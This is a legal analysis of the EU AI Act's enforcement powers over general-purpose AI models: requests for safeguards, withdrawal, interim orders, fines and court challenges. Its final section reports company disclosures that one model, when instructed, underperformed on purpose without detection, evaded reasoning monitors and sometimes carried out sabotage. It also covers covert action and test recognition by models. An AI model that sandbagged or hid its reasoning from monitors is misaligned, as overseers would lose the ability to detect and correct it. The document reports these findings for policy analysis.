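The drafters may have expected point (b) to cover Article 55, since both concern systemic risk. Point (b) can be used when a model has weak safeguards, but not when a provider has failed to report an incident, because a report is not a mitigation measure and an evaluation of the model would not show that the report was missing.

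### Point (b) and the evaluation

The Commission can request safeguards under point (b) only after evaluating the model, and the concern must come from that evaluation. An incident report, a qualified alert or a whistleblower's memo can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model, but none is enough for a request under point (b). The same applies to a provider's admission that it cannot tell how dangerous its model is.

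The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". In ordinary usage, a concern requires less than proof that harm will occur, but a substantiated one needs evidence that others can check. For example, evaluators might let an agent attack a replica of a hospital network 50 times. If it shuts the network down 12 times and the logs show how, the Commission has a strong case for requesting safeguards, even though nobody has attacked a real hospital. If it succeeds once and the evaluators cannot reproduce the result, they have reason to keep testing, but the provider could fairly say that the concern is not yet substantiated.

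Point (b) does not require a breach of the Act. A provider that has fully followed the Code of Practice can still receive a request if the evaluation finds a serious risk that the provider's own tests missed.

The Commission can choose how precisely to describe the measure. It could ask the hospital agent's provider to install a particular filter, or to reduce the number of successful attacks to a certain level by any method. A target level is easier to check with a second evaluation, and it lets the provider, which knows the model better, find the cheapest solution.

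### Two readings of point (c)

The only condition on point (c) is "necessary and appropriate", which applies to all three points. Point (c) can be read as a free-standing power, which would let the Commission request a withdrawal without first requesting anything else, or as a last step, available only after a request under point (a) or (b) has failed.

The wording of Article 93 favours reading point (c) as a free-standing power. The legislators attached a condition to point (b) but none to point (c), and they did not put the points in a sequence. By contrast, under Article 79, which covers risky AI systems, a national authority first requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and imposes its own ban only if the company fails to act in time.

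Recital 164 gives each reading some support. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164*, it provides that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests for measures, including risk mitigation and "restricting the making available on the market, withdrawing or recalling the model". It does not require the Commission to try the milder measures first. But it presents all of them as ways to enforce a provider's duties, so the Commission should be able to name a duty that the provider has breached or is likely to breach.

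Article 88 supports the same reading. It gives the Commission powers to "supervise and enforce Chapter V", according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The most natural reading is that a withdrawal must be necessary to enforce that chapter. Since Chapter V includes Article 55, point (c) may partly fill the gap in point (a). If a provider refused to do any adversarial testing, the Commission could ask it to restrict the model until it had done so.

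The best argument for the last-step reading is proportionality, a general principle of EU law. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice held that an authority with a choice of suitable measures must use the least onerous one. If the hospital agent's provider can stop the attacks within two days by blocking unverified customers from running code, withdrawal is unnecessary.

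Proportionality does not require the Commission to formally request a milder measure before a restriction if the milder measure would not work. For example, if a provider has already tried two filters and testers got past both within hours, the Commission does not have to request a third before it asks for a restriction, but it would have to explain why another filter would probably fail as well.

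Commentators have touched on the question without arguing for a particular reading. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, comes closest to the last-step reading. He describes the Commission's powers over information, evaluation and measures as "designed to escalate in sequence", and restriction, withdrawal and recall as "the most extreme case". But he also writes that the AI Office can require measures when it identifies non-compliance or serious systemic risk, without making an earlier request a condition. The Future of Life Institute's overview on its EU AI Act website fits the free-standing reading, because it mentions the evaluation only for mitigation measures and lists restriction, withdrawal and recall without a condition.

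In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". A later Commission FAQ indicates that the AI Office expects to use its formal powers when voluntary discussions are not enough, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an article by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. A company could cite these statements if the Commission requested a withdrawal without warning, but they describe how the Commission intends to use its discretion and do not add a condition to Article 93.

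Point (c) seems better read as free-standing, so the Commission can go straight to it. But a court would expect the Commission to show that milder measures would not have been enough. If it chose withdrawal, it would also be expected to show why a restriction, which is usually less onerous, would not have been enough.

The wording of point (c) also covers general-purpose models without systemic risk. The Commission could in theory request the recall of a small model because its maker had never published a training summary, but this would almost certainly be disproportionate unless the maker had ignored every other request.

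### Why the Act says "request"

The Act does not explain why it uses the word "request" for a measure as severe as a recall, but the word fits because the provider has to carry out the measure. The Commission cannot itself turn off a model in an American data centre. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission also lacks a direct power to inspect premises when it supervises models. To check whether a provider has complied, it would have to rely mainly on information requests and further evaluations.

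Unlike Article 91 on information, Article 93 does not state that the provider "shall" comply. The EU AI Act overview instead bases the duty to comply on Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission.

The threat of a fine makes the request binding in practice. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". A provider that refused a clear written request would struggle to argue that the refusal was unintentional.

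The provider could still argue that the request was unlawful. Recital 169, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to fines for ignoring measures that the Commission requested "in accordance with this Regulation". If the Commission requested safeguards under point (b) without having evaluated the model, the provider would have a good defence. But refusing would be a considerable risk, because the provider would find out whether it was right only after the Commission had decided on a fine or a court had ruled.

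In urgent cases, the Commission can also *order* interim measures under its implementing regulation.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may also start a structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and the Commission has signalled that it prefers to talk first. In July 2026, a Commission official said that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

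A provider gains little by prolonging a structured dialogue with the Commission. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and inviting the provider to a dialogue restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

During the dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate the risk. The Commission may then adopt a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action". The provider avoids a formal request, and the Commission gets safeguards without having to prove a breach. The procedure has three limits:

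- The commitments must address a systemic risk, so a provider cannot use them to settle a dispute over its copyright policy.
- The provider must offer them during a structured dialogue, which only the AI Office can start.
- The Commission can reject an offer, even a reasonable one, and request a measure instead.

Christoph compares the commitment procedure in Article 93 with EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. He thinks the procedure could become a powerful tool if the AI Office uses it early and transparently. However, in competition cases the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments before it accepts them. Article 93 requires neither, so outside experts may have no chance to point out a weak commitment before it becomes binding.

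A useful commitment is specific enough for the AI Office to check. For example, the hospital agent's provider might promise to verify every EU customer that lets the agent run code, to have outside testers attack the safeguards every three months, and to tell the AI Office within five days if the testers succeed more than once in 50 attempts. The AI Office would have nothing to measure if the provider only promised to "continue investing in safety".

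The Act is less clear about what happens when a provider breaks a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure the Commission requested, but a commitment is something the provider offered. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly allows fines for breaking commitments. Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine the provider if breaking the commitment also breached Article 55. It could also formally request the promised safeguard and fine the provider if it refused.

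If the Commission had already opened and closed proceedings for a fine, it can reopen them. Article 6 of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows this when:

- the provider does not respect its binding commitments;
- the measures prove ineffective;
- the Commission closed the case on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risk changes significantly.

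These grounds are useful because a safeguard that works against today's attackers may fail a year later. A provider that has kept all its commitments could therefore still face new proceedings if the model's risk increases. If the Commission accepted the commitments without opening proceedings, it would have to start proceedings rather than reopen them, and the provider would probably object that the Commission had declared the matter closed. Keeping the commitments can still help a provider that later faces a fine, because the Commission must take them into account when it sets the amount.

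### The provider's right to be heard

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's regulation on product safety checks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, Article 18 of that regulation applies "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. National authorities also follow Article 18 when they take a dangerous toy or machine off the market.

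Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for its measure, inform the company without delay and tell it how and by when it can challenge the measure. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to present its views. Article 18 refers to remedies under national law, which for a Commission measure would have to mean the EU courts.

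A request for a measure is the most obvious case that Article 94 could cover, because fines have their own hearing rules. Recital 164 also describes the Article 94 rights as a safeguard for providers. However, Article 18 refers to a "measure, decision or order", and a provider might worry that a "request" is none of these.

Under the implementing regulation, time periods start on the working day after the event. If the Commission told a provider on Monday 1 February 2027 that it intended to request a withdrawal, the 10 working days would run from Tuesday 2 February to Monday 15 February. The Commission could set a longer period or grant an extension.

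The Commission can act before hearing the provider if the matter is too urgent because of health, safety or other public interests that the law protects. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. If evaluators found that anyone with an ordinary account could get the hospital agent to shut down real networks, the Commission could request a restriction that day and hear the provider the following week.

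Article 18 requires the Commission to state its grounds but not to disclose its evidence. The implementing regulation grants access to the file only after the Commission has sent preliminary findings, a stage in proceedings for a fine. The Commission could therefore tell a provider that its agent shut down the replica network 12 times in 50, but withhold the logs. The provider could then invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives people access to their file, subject to confidentiality. The Commission would have good reason to share the logs anyway, because the provider needs them to fix the problem.

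The time limits also show how much depends on the reading of point (c). On the free-standing reading, a Commission that already had strong evidence could request a withdrawal after a hearing of 10 working days, or two weeks. On the last-step reading, it might first have to go through point (b):

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Evaluation, if it takes the 20 days that the Code suggests for most risks | 20 |
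| Hearing on the request for safeguards | 10 |
| Time for the provider to comply (an assumption) | 15 |
| Hearing on the request for withdrawal | 10 |
| **Total** | **55** |

That is eleven weeks, not counting the time needed to consult the AI Board, get access to the model and write up the results. Article 93 sets no deadline for the provider to carry out a measure, so the Commission has to set one in each request.

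### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in practice

Article 3 in the European Commission's text defines "making available on the market" as supplying an AI model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A restriction can therefore limit who gets the model, what they may use it for or which features they can use.

For withdrawal and recall, the definitions for AI systems have to serve as a guide: a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers what customers already have. What this involves for a model depends on how the provider supplies it:

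| Measure | Model that the provider hosts | Model built into other firms' products | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limit access to vetted customers or switch off some features | Refuse new customers or prohibit certain uses | Stop offering the files or limit the provider's own hosted version |
| Withdrawal | Close the service to EU customers | Stop supplying the model to the firms | Delete the files and ask other sites to do the same |
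| Recall | Usually the same as withdrawal | Also disable copies on customers' own machines | Ask everyone with a copy to delete it |

A hosted model is the easiest to restrict or withdraw. The provider can block EU accounts within hours and restore them if the Commission reverses its decision. Withdrawal and recall are nearly the same for a hosted model, because customers never have a copy of it. Each answer is arguably a new supply, so a provider that stops supplying the model also stops its use. Some customers might get around the block by connecting through another country, and the provider would have to take reasonable steps to prevent this.

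A model built into other products is harder to remove because many of the people affected did nothing wrong. Suppose a firm in Lyon sells a tool that summarises court judgments to 3,000 law offices. If the provider of the underlying model withdraws it, the tool stops working until the firm has connected and tested another model, which might take six weeks. Article 94 gives only the model's provider the right to be heard, so the firm might first learn of the withdrawal from that provider.

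The Commission would still have to consider the firm when it assessed proportionality. If the danger came from agents that run code, the Commission could ask the provider to disable that feature immediately and keep the summaries available. If the danger affected the whole model, it could give the Lyon firm a few weeks to switch while closing the model to new customers. The provider might also be able to replace the model with an earlier version, which would keep most products working, perhaps less well. Copies of a closed model on customers' own servers would need separate treatment, and the provider could disable them only if it had kept the technical means or a contractual right to do so.

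A recall is hardest to carry out when a model's weights have been published, because the provider cannot disable copies that people downloaded before the Commission requested the recall. The provider may also be unable to revoke the licence, since common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable.

The definition of recall helps the provider here because it covers measures "aiming to" return or disable a system, whether or not they succeed. By analogy, a provider could comply by deleting its own files, asking hosting sites to remove theirs and notifying the downstream firms it knows about. It could also argue that a recall is disproportionate if it would barely reduce the risk. The Commission could answer that fewer new downloads would still reduce the risk, particularly if most people get the model from the provider's own page.

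Other people might copy a model's weights within hours of publication, so a restriction on an open-weight model would do the most good before then. But Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, so a company that had not yet published its weights could argue that Article 93 did not apply to it. The Commission could reply that, under its guidelines, a provider's duties start with the pre-training run. If that argument failed, the Commission could act only after the weights were public.

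## Interim bans, fines and court challenges

A request under Article 93 normally follows a hearing and leaves the provider to carry out the measure. The Commission can move faster under Article 5(3) of its implementing regulation, which lets it order a provider to act before it has opened any proceedings. Such an order can keep a model off the EU market. The AI Act does not mention these orders for models, and an industry lobby group argues that the Commission had no right to create them.

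### What the Commission must show for an interim order

In the European Commission's final text, an order under Article 5(3) has three conditions:

- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.
- The Commission has made a "prima facie finding of an infringement" of the Act.
- The Commission has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.

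A prima facie finding is a provisional conclusion that the evidence so far points to a breach, although a full investigation could still show otherwise. For example, the hospital agent might already be on sale and have shut down the networks of two real hospitals, and the provider's answer to an information request might show that it did no adversarial testing before release. The missing tests would point to a breach of Article 55, and the shutdowns would show the risk of serious damage. If new customers were signing up every day, the matter would also be urgent. The Commission could then order the provider to stop supplying the model, even if the Commission had not yet evaluated it.

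If the provider had done all the tests the Act requires and nobody had expected the agent's abilities, the Commission would have no basis for finding an infringement, even provisionally. It would have to evaluate the model and request safeguards, or immediately request a restriction.

| | Interim order, Article 5(3) | Safeguards, Article 93(1)(b) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93(1)(c) |
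|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Order | Request | Request |
| Evaluation needed first? | No | Yes | No, on the free-standing reading |
| Breach of the Act needed? | Yes, prima facie | No | Not in the article, though Recital 164 suggests a link to a duty |
| Level of risk | Urgent risk of serious damage | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | None stated, but the measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
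| Timing | Only before fine proceedings open | Any time | Any time |
| Fine for refusing? | No express ground | Yes | Yes |

Oddly, the toughest-sounding measure, in the last row, has the weakest penalty. Article 101 allows fines for refusing an Article 93 request but does not mention orders under the implementing regulation. The Commission could still fine the provider for the infringement that justified the order, or repeat the demand as an Article 93 request and fine the provider for refusing that.

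Article 5(3) also sets no maximum duration for an order and does not require the Commission to open proceedings afterwards. The word "interim" implies that the order must end, and a court would probably object if the Commission left one in place for a year without investigating further.

Uuk asked the Commission to amend the draft to confirm that the power covers models already on the market and to allow its use after proceedings have opened. The Commission made neither change. The first omission probably matters little, because every further sale of an existing model also counts as making it available. The second matters more, because if a new danger emerges three months into a fine case, the Commission can no longer use Article 5(3) and has to rely on Article 93.

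### Whether a procedural regulation can create this power

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under two provisions of the AI Act, both reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 92(6) requires it to set out the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires it to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine.

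An order to keep a model off the market fits neither description well. It is not part of an evaluation, and it does not safeguard the provider. It also comes before proceedings open, so the Commission would struggle to call it an arrangement for conducting them. The regulation's recitals do not explain the power. The closest is Recital 2, under which the Commission can still "request measures" before it opens proceedings, but that wording comes from Article 93.

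CCIA Europe objected to the draft on this ground, arguing that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements, and that the AI Act and the EU's product safety regulation give powers of this kind only over AI systems. It added that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. The software lobby BSA made a more general demand in its press statement *EU* (2026), that the regulation "remain within the scope agreed by co-legislators", but its complaints were about access to models.

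CCIA Europe overstates one part of its case, since Article 93 clearly lets the Commission request the restriction or withdrawal of a model. But the legislators knew how to provide for *provisional* bans, as they did for systems in Article 79, and they did not do so for models.

The case law also supports the objection. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a dispute over the EU's network of job centres, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it. Creating a power to issue binding bans looks more like supplementing the law than adding detail to it.

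Uuk defended Article 5(3) in his submission for the Future of Life Institute. He argued that it follows the precautionary principle, that credible product safety law needs such a power, and that failures in a general-purpose model can spread quickly to the firms and people who use it. These are good reasons to grant such a power, but they do not show that Article 92(6) or 101(6) grants it.

Competition law offers a better legal defence. In *Camera Care* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because it needed them to make its final decisions effective. The Commission could argue by analogy that its exclusive power to enforce the rules for models would be of little use if a dangerous model stayed on sale throughout an investigation. It could add that the member states'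 representatives on the committee that examines implementing acts gave a favourable opinion on the text.

The analogy has two weaknesses. First, the Court allowed only indispensable measures, and the Commission can already act quickly against models by requesting a restriction under Article 93(1)(c) and, in urgent cases, hearing the provider afterwards. Second, the Court held in *Ford* (1984) that interim measures must stay within what the Commission could order in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 can end in a fine but not a ban, so the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 as the final power that the interim order protects.

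Together, these arguments make Article 5(3) vulnerable. The Commission's position would improve if a court adopted the last-step reading of Article 93(1)(c), because the Commission would then have no quick way to get a dangerous model off the market and could more plausibly call interim orders indispensable. On the free-standing reading, a cautious Commission would make an urgent request under Article 93 instead, since nobody doubts that the Act provides for such requests.

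The period for challenging the regulation directly ended in mid-October 2026. A provider challenging an interim order it has received can still argue that Article 5(3) is invalid.

### The right to be heard before an interim order

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3), or at least to add the hearing rights from the product safety regulation and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final text contains neither safeguard. The draft wording in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* is almost the same as the final version.

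Providers may still get a hearing. They could rely on Article 94, which gives them 10 working days to respond. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them. A court would probably apply one or both to an interim order. But because the order requires urgency, the Commission would often have a case for acting first and hearing the provider within days.

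### When the Commission can impose a fine

Article 101 gives four grounds for a fine, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces from the consolidated Act. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of these ways:

- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
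- it failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- it failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Only the infringement ground requires the Commission to prove that the provider broke the rules on models. The other three allow fines for obstructing the Commission's work.

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of €500 million is €15 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies:

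| Provider | Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| Large developer | €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The rule is much harsher on the start-up. Article 99, which covers most fines for AI *systems*, caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no similar concession. The start-up could therefore be fined up to €1.2 million for breaking the transparency rules for its chatbot, and up to €15 million for breaking the rules for the model behind it.

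The start-up would be unlikely to face a fine near the maximum, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. Signing the Code can also reduce a fine, because commitments in a code of practice count in the same way as those under Article 93. Article 101 does not specify the size of the reduction.

For a large group, the maximum fine may depend on whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the provider, while Article 99 uses the broader term "undertaking", which in competition law can cover a parent company and its subsidiaries. If a subsidiary with €1 billion in sales develops a model and its group has sales of €200 billion, the maximum is €30 million if only the subsidiary's turnover counts and €6 billion if the whole group's does. The subsidiary would argue that the wording supports the lower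 maximum. The Commission could reply that this would let a group limit its fines by putting its models in a small company.

Article 101 and the implementing regulation also mention *periodic penalty payments*, which normally accumulate for each day a company fails to comply. Uuk pointed out that neither text sets out the grounds, procedure or maximum for them. Without a legal basis for daily payments, the Commission would probably have to impose a single fine and start again if the provider still didn't comply. For a company that earns several million euros a day from a model in the EU, a single fine may be cheaper than withdrawing the model.

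### From the opening of proceedings to preliminary findings

The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. By then, the provider may have answered several information requests and given evaluators access to its model. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for opening proceedings or reaching a decision.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings that set out what the Commission thinks the provider did wrong. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for an extension, as with an access decision. The draft regulation allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission may ignore late replies.

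The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 words. Annexes that only provide evidence do not count toward the limit, so a provider can attach its full test logs but cannot move its legal arguments into an annex. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive the page limit in complex cases, but the final text has no waiver.

BSA objected that providers would have no right to an oral hearing and no independent hearing officer, both of which are standard in EU competition cases. The Commission added neither. A hearing could help in technical disputes, such as when a provider thinks evaluators misread its logs, because a half-hour exchange between engineers might settle what several written submissions would not. The regulation does not prevent the Commission from holding such a meeting, but the provider cannot insist on one.

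### Access to the Commission's file

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the evidence. The Commission must give it every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. It must also open the full, unredacted file to a small number of lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names. These people may not work for the provider or show it what they have read.

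The file may contain other companies' secrets. For instance, the Commission might compare the provider's safety margins with those in a rival's Model Report. The provider's outside experts could read the rival's report and help argue that the comparison was unfair, but the provider's own engineers could not read it. If one of these experts takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it ends, the expert and the provider must tell the Commission.

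In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the provider's need for the document in its defence. The provider has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, so it could see the test results behind a qualified alert but not the panel members' discussion of them.

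The outside experts have one week from receiving the documents to request a non-confidential version that they can share with the provider. If a company claims that some information is confidential and the Commission disagrees, the company has one week to object. After notifying its decision, the Commission must wait at least another week before disclosing the information. These two weeks could use up most of a 21-day reply period, so a provider would be wise to ask for an extension as soon as it learns of a dispute.

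CCIA Europe thought these rules would expose too many trade secrets and wanted a need-to-know limit. Uuk asked for an explicit rule keeping complainants' identities confidential, because they often depend on the provider they accuse. The final text protects "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants, so a firm that complains should ask the Commission at the outset to treat its name as confidential.

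### Closing a case, reopening it and time limits

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. CCIA Europe complained that the power to reopen closed cases would leave providers in permanent uncertainty, and it wanted to limit reopening to cases with significant new evidence. The final regulation lists grounds for reopening, such as broken commitments, but introduces them with "including", so the Commission could reopen a case for another reason if it could justify doing so.

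The five-year limitation period for a fine starts when the conduct occurs or, if it continues, when it stops. Any step the Commission takes in its investigation, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period, but the ten-year limit still applies. For example, if a provider fixes inadequate cybersecurity on 1 October 2026, the Commission initially has until 1 October 2031 to impose a fine. If it sends an information request on 1 October 2030, the deadline moves to 1 October 2035. Another request in 2034 would restart the five years, but the ten-year limit ends the period on 1 October 2036. If the case spends two years in court, that limit moves to October 2038.

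CCIA Europe proposed that each step pause the period instead of restarting it. The Commission kept the restart, which EU competition law also uses. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can restart too.

### What a provider can challenge in court

A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, to annul a Commission decision. It has two months from notification to do so under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, plus 10 days under the court's rules. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

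A provider cannot challenge every step of a case. In *IBM* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company could not challenge the opening of competition proceedings or the preliminary charges against it, because these were only steps towards a final decision. A provider would similarly have to wait for the decision on a fine before contesting preliminary findings, but it could challenge an interim order immediately, because the order binds it.

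Whether a provider can challenge an Article 93 request in court is less clear, because requests normally have no binding effect. But the courts judge an act by its effects rather than its name, and a provider that refuses this request risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, so the General Court would probably accept the challenge. A provider that disagrees with a request is therefore safer challenging it within the time limit. If it waits until the Commission fines it for refusing, the court may treat the request as final and decline to examine whether it was lawful.

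The courts have more power over fines than over restrictions. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. It can annul a withdrawal in whole or in part, but it cannot replace it with a milder measure. If it thought a filter would have been enough, it would annul the withdrawal, and the Commission would have to start again with a request for a filter.

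Judges are unlikely to redo the Commission's technical assessments, such as how dangerous the hospital agent is. Under the approach in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, they check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion. They could annul a withdrawal if the Commission had ignored test runs in which the provider's filter worked, or if its evaluators had tested an outdated version of the model.

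### Suspending a measure until judgment

Going to court does not suspend a Commission measure. Under Article 278 of the Treaty, the provider has to ask for a suspension, and the president of the General Court normally decides on it. The provider must show three things:

- its legal arguments are serious enough to deserve a full hearing;
- it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment;
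- its interest in a suspension outweighs the public interest in keeping the measure.

The dispute over Article 5(3) should be serious enough to meet the first condition. The second is harder for a large company to meet. Unless lost revenue threatens a company's survival, EU courts usually treat it as reparable because the company can claim compensation later. A start-up that earns 70% of its revenue from one model in the EU could argue that its survival is at risk. A developer with billions in sales elsewhere would need to show another kind of harm, such as permanently losing customers to a rival.

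Microsoft failed to show such harm in 2004, when it asked the court to suspend an order requiring it to share technical information with competitors and offer a version of Windows without its media player. The court's president refused, and the judgment in the main case came almost three years later, in September 2007. A model withdrawn for that long would probably be obsolete by the time its provider won.

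The public interest can lead a court to refuse to suspend a measure even when the measure causes serious harm. In 1996, the Court of Justice refused to suspend the EU's ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis because protecting public health outweighed the damage to the industry. The Commission would rely on this reasoning to defend withdrawing a model that could help people make biological weapons, but its argument would be weaker for a model whose only fault was a missing summary of its training data.

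A provider may have a better chance of persuading a court to suspend a decision that demands access to its model's weights, because annulling the decision later would not undo the disclosure. Amazon won a suspension on similar grounds in 2023, when it objected to publishing details of its advertising under the EU's law on online platforms. The Court of Justice overturned the suspension in 2024, accepting that the harm might be irreparable but giving priority to the aims of the law.

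A fine is less urgent than a market ban, because a company can normally give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying while its case is pending. If the company wins, it loses little more than the cost of the guarantee. A provider whose model the Commission has taken off the market has no equivalent way to postpone its losses.

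## Whether a developer's admitted uncertainty can trigger the powers

A company sometimes writes that it cannot tell how dangerous its model is, which gives the Commission part of its evidence, though the Commission has to gather most of it itself. On the basis of that statement alone, the Commission can ask questions and, if the model has systemic risk, test it. It cannot request safeguards, impose an interim ban or fine the company without more evidence, and it could rarely restrict the model. How useful the statement is to the Commission depends on what the company is unsure about.

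### What a company can be unsure about

A *capability doubt* arises when a company's tests do not show whether its model has crossed a capability limit the company set, such as being able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. More testing usually resolves the doubt within weeks.

A *safeguard doubt* is uncertainty about the protections around the model. The company knows roughly what the model can do, but it is unsure whether its filters stop determined attackers or whether its monitoring would catch an agent that misbehaves. It can reduce this doubt by attacking its own safeguards and counting how often they fail.

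An *alignment doubt* is about the model's goals. The company has found no sign that the model pursues goals of its own, but its tests cannot rule this out.

A company can often respond to a doubt by assuming the worst. If it is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability limit, it can apply the stricter safeguards as though it had. If it is unsure about a monitor, it can check whether its other protections are enough without it. If it is unsure whether the model is aligned, it would have to assume that the model will work against the company and show that its security would hold anyway. That is much harder, especially when the model writes part of the company's code.

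### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, contains the year's clearest admission of doubt about a model's capabilities. The model was Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Under the company's risk rules, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. After several days of strong test results, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

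On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI ended this uncertainty on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). The uncertainty had lasted 25 days, all before release, when the Commission's power over the model was open to dispute.

Two days later, as OpenAI began releasing the model, it disclosed a doubt about one of its safeguards, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls what it writes in that reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. In the model's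 technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI qualified the finding by noting that the evidence came largely from tests in which staff had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. The finding therefore shows that Astra can hide things from a monitor when told to, but it shows much less about whether Astra would do so unprompted.

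Anthropic's documents contain a more general alignment doubt. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, the company assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), adds that the company's broadened alignment testing "still has limits". The reasoning behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argues there that severe misalignment running through a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. If it had, the company rates its chance of preventing catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely". It lists four limitations:

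- models may be better at covert action than Anthropic believes;
- abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow;
- models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes;
- some misalignment may appear only in particular situations, and be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic reported that in 36% of its behavioural test transcripts for Opus 5.5, the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The share rose to 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.2, cheema found little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results look too good, but the suspicion could also change choices unrelated to safety.

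Outside experts had not settled the matter either. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, but its summary covers the model's effect on AI research and does not assess alignment. METR staff did review the misalignment argument in the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions.

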